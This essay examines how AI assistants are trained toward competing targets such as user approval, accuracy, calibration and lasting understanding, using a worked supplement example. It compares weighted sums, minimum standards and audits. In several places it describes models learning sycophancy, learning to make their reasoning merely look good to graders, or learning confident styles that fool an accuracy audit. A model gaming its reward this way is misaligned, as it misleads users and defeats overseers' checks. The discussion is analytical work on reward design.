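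A developer's stated aims can differ from what its reward signals encourage. OpenAI calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and says that its models do not yet fully match it. Training can lag behind changes to the document or accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts it, and it cannot cover every situation. A model may also produce the right output in training for the wrong reason and then behave differently elsewhere. Guo and Wolfe (2026) released tests that measure how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, but the tests do not measure what users believe after using the models.

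OpenAI has also named some of its reward signals, including correctness and user ratings. Without knowing how OpenAI weights them, nobody outside the company can work out how much accuracy a model could give up for approval and still increase its total reward. Anthropic has said Claude helps produce training data from the constitution, including rankings of possible responses. This connects the constitution to training more directly, but outsiders can't tell from it how the rankings balance one aim against another.

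### Questions with no agreed answer

For moral questions, OpenAI wants the assistant to give relevant context, such as laws and cultural perspectives, without taking a stance. It makes an exception for fundamental human rights, so the assistant should say plainly that slavery is wrong. On topics with several serious perspectives, the assistant should give the strongest arguments for each and divide space among them according to how widely people accept them and how well the evidence supports them. These criteria can conflict, for example when 60% of the public believes a claim that only a tenth of the relevant studies support, because no division of space is proportionate to both.

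Many contested questions have a factual part that a developer can score. For example, whether to raise the minimum wage depends partly on how many jobs the increase would eliminate. An assistant can estimate how likely a given loss is, and later data can support or undermine that estimate. The decision also depends on how to weigh lost jobs against higher pay, which a developer can't score because no data will show which weighting is correct.

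When nobody knows the answer to a question, graders could score the reasoning instead of the conclusion. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* proposes this for AI systems that carry out research. Graders would reward a system for updating sensibly on evidence and identifying important uncertainties. To keep graders from rewarding agreement with their own views, the developer would pick topics on which the graders have no strong views, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and avoid topics like gun control. The developer would then check the method on withheld data, for example by testing whether a system trained only on material up to 2020 can anticipate later discoveries.

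The proposal reduces graders' bias but doesn't remove it, because a question about wages can still provoke a grader's general feelings about government. The essay also acknowledges the more serious risk that a model trained on graders' opinions of its reasoning will learn to make its reasoning look good to them. Such a model could reason well about student loans and still give politicians whatever analysis suits the ideology of the day. A commenter adds that AI research may contain subtle mistakes that graders can hardly distinguish from good work. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had that difficulty even on questions with known answers. Scoring the reasoning is therefore more useful as a supplement to forecasts that can later be checked than as a replacement for them.

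### What users may want to specify

A developer can avoid some paternalism by letting people choose how they receive information. *Epistemic Alignment* (Clark, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examined interfaces in which users had to express such choices in ordinary prose. Its framework identifies ten challenges, including how much an assistant should hedge, how wide a range of viewpoints it should include, when it should decline to answer and how users can check its citations. The framework represents a user's preferences as a profile with three parts.

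| Part of the profile | What it records | What the woman might choose |
|---|---|---|
| *r*ᵤ, from 0 to 1 | How she trades false information against missing information; 0 puts avoiding errors first and 1 puts coverage first | 0.2, because a false claim about safety could hurt her |
| *p*ᵤ | Which of two possible responses she prefers | A short summary over a long one |
| *t*ᵤ | Which aids for judging reliability she wants, each marked 0 or 1 | Citations and confidence figures |

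The assistant has a profile of the same kind, and problems arise when it differs too much from the user's. Suppose the assistant has found ten claims about the supplement, each with a 50% to 95% chance of being true. A user with *r* near 0 should see only the few most likely to be true, while a user with *r* near 1 might want all ten. The underlying distinction between error and ignorance comes from Goldman.

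Clark and colleagues also collected 128 custom instructions that people had posted on Reddit. About 92% addressed at least one of the ten challenges, and 80% addressed several. None contained the word "sycophancy", but some people told the assistant to challenge them or to have its own opinions, which shows that some users want more from an assistant than agreement. However, people who post their instructions online are unusually interested in controlling an assistant, and the analysis was likely to find the ten challenges because it started from them.

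A review of OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies and features in early 2025 found that both companies offered custom instructions. Neither had structured settings for matters such as uncertainty or citation standards, or a way for users to check that the assistant had followed their preferences.

Users should not control every part of an answer. Clark and colleagues warn that tailoring answers to preferences above everything else leads to sycophancy. The woman can reasonably decide whether she gets one sentence or ten, but if she could also set the probability that her supplement works, she would learn nothing from the answer. Users also don't always benefit from the features they ask for. The paper cites an experiment by Ding and colleagues in which adding citations increased people's trust even when the citations were randomly generated.

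### Combining approval and accuracy

However carefully a developer chooses the targets, training requires some way of combining them. Suppose answer 1 scores 0.9 for approval and 0.5 for accuracy, and answer 2 scores 0.6 for approval and 0.8 for accuracy. A weighted sum gives approval a weight *w* and accuracy the rest:

score = *w* · approval + (1 − *w*) · accuracy.

Answer 1's score minus answer 2's is 0.3*w* − 0.3(1 − *w*), or 0.6*w* − 0.3, so answer 1 scores higher when *w* is above 0.5. For example, answer 2 scores higher at *w* = 0.3, by 0.74 to 0.62, and answer 1 scores higher at *w* = 0.7, by 0.78 to 0.66.

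The weights can be a misleading guide to which measure influences training most, because training responds to differences between answers. Suppose approval has a weight of 0.2 and accuracy 0.8, but the model's possible answers range from 0.3 to 0.9 for approval and only from 0.70 to 0.80 for accuracy. Approval can then change the total by 0.12 and accuracy by 0.08, so approval has more influence despite its smaller weight.

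If the developer instead requires an accuracy of at least 0.7, answer 1 is rejected regardless of its approval score or how the scores are weighted. EDUARDO's gates against false statements and handing over solutions work this way. But if approval alone ranks the answers that pass, accuracy above the minimum earns nothing extra. A third answer with 0.95 for approval and 0.70 for accuracy would beat answer 2, so training would tend to produce answers that barely pass. A strict minimum also gives a weak model little to learn from, because an answer that scores 0.69 is treated the same as one that scores 0.20.

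The developer can also leave accuracy out of the reward and use it only for auditing. In this example, training on approval would favour answer 1, and the audit would then reveal that answer's low accuracy. An audit can lead a developer to stop or change the training, but it doesn't itself teach the model to be accurate. The audit also stops being an independent check if the developer keeps adjusting the training until the audit looks good.

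All three methods depend on the accuracy measure, which can be wrong. The next table compares a weighted sum with *w* = 0.3, a minimum accuracy score of 0.7 followed by a choice based on approval, and an audit that flags accuracy scores below 0.7. The checker overrates answer 1 by 0.25 in the third column, perhaps because the answer sounds confident, and underrates answer 2 by 0.15 in the last column, perhaps because that answer hedges.

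| Method | Checker is right | Checker overrates answer 1 | Checker underrates answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Answer 2 | Answer 1 | Answer 2, narrowly |
| Minimum standard | Answer 2 | Answer 1 | Neither passes |
| Approval with an audit | Answer 1, alarm | Answer 1, no alarm | Answer 1, alarm |

When the checker overrates answer 1, the weighted sum ranks it higher once approval's weight exceeds one seventh. A developer who had cautiously set the weight at 0.3 would still get the wrong answer. The minimum standard fails more abruptly, because answer 1 now passes at 0.75 and wins on approval. If the checker underrates answer 2 instead, the minimum excludes both answers, and a model trained on many such cases may learn to say very little.

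Random errors tend to cancel out in a weighted sum, but they don't cancel out in the same way under a minimum standard. If the checker's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, answer 2 fails about 16% of the time and answer 1 passes about 2% of the time.

Using a flawed measure in the audit rather than the reward gives the model less opportunity to learn to exploit the measure's flaws, because training doesn't directly optimize for it. But this protection is incomplete. Users and an accuracy checker may both rate confident answers too highly, in which case a model that learns to sound confident to win users' approval would also score higher on the audit.

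These differences suggest a separate use for each method. Minimum standards suit faults that a checker can recognise reliably, such as invented sources. A weighted sum suits qualities where more is better, as long as the developer examines the spread of each measure as well as its weight. The audit should measure something not included in the reward, ideally the beliefs of real users who played no part in training.

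### Does training on one target improve the others?

Combining targets would be easier if progress on one brought progress on the rest. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examined this for models' own reasoning. It describes truth-seeking as a model's ability to challenge its existing beliefs through reasoning, and splits its absence into seven kinds of failure:

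- hiding confusion about basic concepts behind technical detail
- avoiding anything that might offend, even when it matters
- repeating common wisdom instead of finding new ideas
- confirmation bias, which favours what the model already believed
- sycophancy that affects the model's reasoning as well as its final answer
- beliefs that are inconsistent with one another
- claims too vague for anyone to disprove.

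The researchers found potentially usable measures for six of these. An AI judge that used debate covered the first three, and its scores on difficult conceptual questions correlated at 0.595 with people's scores. The measure for vagueness was supposed to test whether a response helped another model predict outside information, but it failed because different predictor models disagreed about which responses helped.

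The measure of confirmation bias needs no answer key. If *b*₀ is a model's credence before it reasons about a question and *b*₁ is its credence afterwards, a good Bayesian's average change should be zero whatever the starting point:

E[*b*₁ − *b*₀ | *b*₀] = 0.

If a model's reasoning moves its probabilities for claims from 70% to 80% on average, and from 30% to 20%, it is predictably reinforcing the model's initial estimates. Checking for this pattern can expose a fault on questions that nobody can yet answer. However, a model that never changes its estimates also passes the check, so the check would be a poor reward by itself.

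When the researchers trained a model on one measure and tested it on another, the training was useless or harmful about half the time. No training on another measure improved forecasting accuracy. Only two combinations showed substantial transfer, each within one subject area: training for consistency on conceptual questions reduced confusion about them, and training for accurate forecasts made forecasts more consistent. Across system prompts, forecasting accuracy also did not correlate with accuracy at reviewing academic papers.

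The researchers got better results by listing the considerations in human-written texts and rewarding the model for the share it mentioned. This produced very large improvements on other subjects and measures, mainly because the model learned to use much longer reasoning. It seemed to get better at thinking of considerations, but not obviously better at weighing them. Training on the Brier score of forecasts improved how the model weighed evidence in forecasting, so the two methods look complementary. But training on considerations first and then on forecasts worked poorly.

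The study describes itself as stage-setting, not conclusive. It checked its measure of consistency partly against models' rankings on LMArena, which come from visitors' votes, so the measure may track approval instead of truth. The study also concerned models' reasoning, not users' beliefs. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that training an assistant for calibration will also make it less sycophantic or a better teacher, and should test each of the three separately.

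### Four answers under six targets

The supplement question shows how much the choice of target matters. Answer A agreed with the woman, B said flatly that the supplement doesn't work, C gave the 30% figure with a summary of the trials, and D led her through the trials and asked for her own estimate. Suppose she gives the supplement a 90% chance of working after A, 10% after B, 30% after C and 40% after D.

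Those credences and the 30% figure from the evidence are enough to calculate the rows for true belief and calibrated confidence. For the decisions row, suppose that taking the supplement means putting off proper treatment. She gains 1 point if the supplement works and loses 1 if it doesn't, and she keeps taking it only if she thinks it is more likely than not to work. The figures for approval, understanding and lasting ability are invented.

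| Target and measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval: rating out of 10 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| True belief: expected credence in the truth | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Calibrated confidence: expected Brier loss (lower is better) | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Better decision: expected value | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Understanding: share who judge a new remedy's trials correctly | 30% | 30% | 40% | 60% |
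| Lasting ability: the same test, unaided, a month later | 30% | 30% | 32% | 45% |

Every answer is best or tied for best under at least one target. B scores highest on true belief because Goldman's straight-line measure gives more credit for overconfidence in the more likely answer. On decisions, B, C and D tie, since all three lead her to stop taking the supplement. That tie depends on the stakes. Suppose the supplement is cheap and harmless, she takes it alongside proper treatment, and she loses only 0.25 if it doesn't work. Taking it is then worthwhile if the chance that it works is above 20%, so she should continue, and B leads her to give up an expected gain of 0.125.

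C's lead on calibration depends on her reading it properly. If she skims the summary and concludes there is a 60% chance, her expected loss is 0.30, which is worse than after B. Skimming is less likely to be a problem with D, but she might abandon it halfway through.

If the developer sets a minimum standard by requiring an expected Brier loss of at most 0.23, only C and D remain. C scores higher on approval and D scores higher on understanding, so the right choice depends on why the user asked.

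### Matching the target to the request

When a user asks for a quick fact, such as the year a supplement went on sale, the question has a settled answer and the stakes are low. The main target should be a true belief, measured with a proper scoring rule so that the assistant admits when it isn't sure. Trainers can then use approval to choose between equally accurate answers, because users can judge whether an answer was too long. The user may never need the information again, so there is no point in testing whether she remembers it a month later.

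Better decisions are hard to use as the main target for high-stakes choices, because the developer doesn't know what is at stake for each user. In the two versions of the supplement decision, the same evidence supported different choices. An assistant rewarded for choices in one version would learn advice that is wrong for people in the other. Calibrated confidence helps in both, since each woman can compare the 30% with her own threshold. The developer should therefore make calibration a minimum standard and add a strong penalty for omitting serious risks. The developer can then rank the answers that meet those standards by decision quality, weighted by the harm of each mistake. User approval should have little weight, because the answer users like most may be dangerous.

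If the user wants a lesson, or a school has assigned one, the target should be the user's success on new problems without help. A masked test like EDUARDO's can provide a reward during training, and a supervised test with real students weeks later can serve as an audit. The developer still needs a minimum standard for factual correctness, because students can apply a wrong method to new problems just as readily as a correct one.

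Developers should treat the facts and values in a political question separately. The factual parts can have the same calibration target as any other forecast, but the developer should not reward movement towards any conclusion about values. Approval can be useful here in a limited way, because supporters and opponents of a policy are good judges of whether an assistant has stated their own case fairly. Each side could rate the summary of its own position, but not the other side's, because many people would be happy to see the opposing case presented badly.

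The audit for political questions can compare users' positions before and after a conversation. If supporters become more supportive and opponents more opposed, the assistant may be confirming what they already think. If both groups move in the same direction, the assistant may be steering them. Accurate information could have the same effect, so the developer would have to read the conversations before deciding that something was wrong.

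The assistant also has to work out what the user wants. "Does this supplement work?" could come from someone who is idly curious, someone about to stop her prescribed medicine, or a nursing student revising for an exam. The assistant could ask, but doing so before every answer would soon become tiresome. C is a reasonable default because it meets the calibration standard and is quick to read. The assistant can add an offer to go through the trials, which takes the curious user almost no time to read and gives the student a way to reach D.
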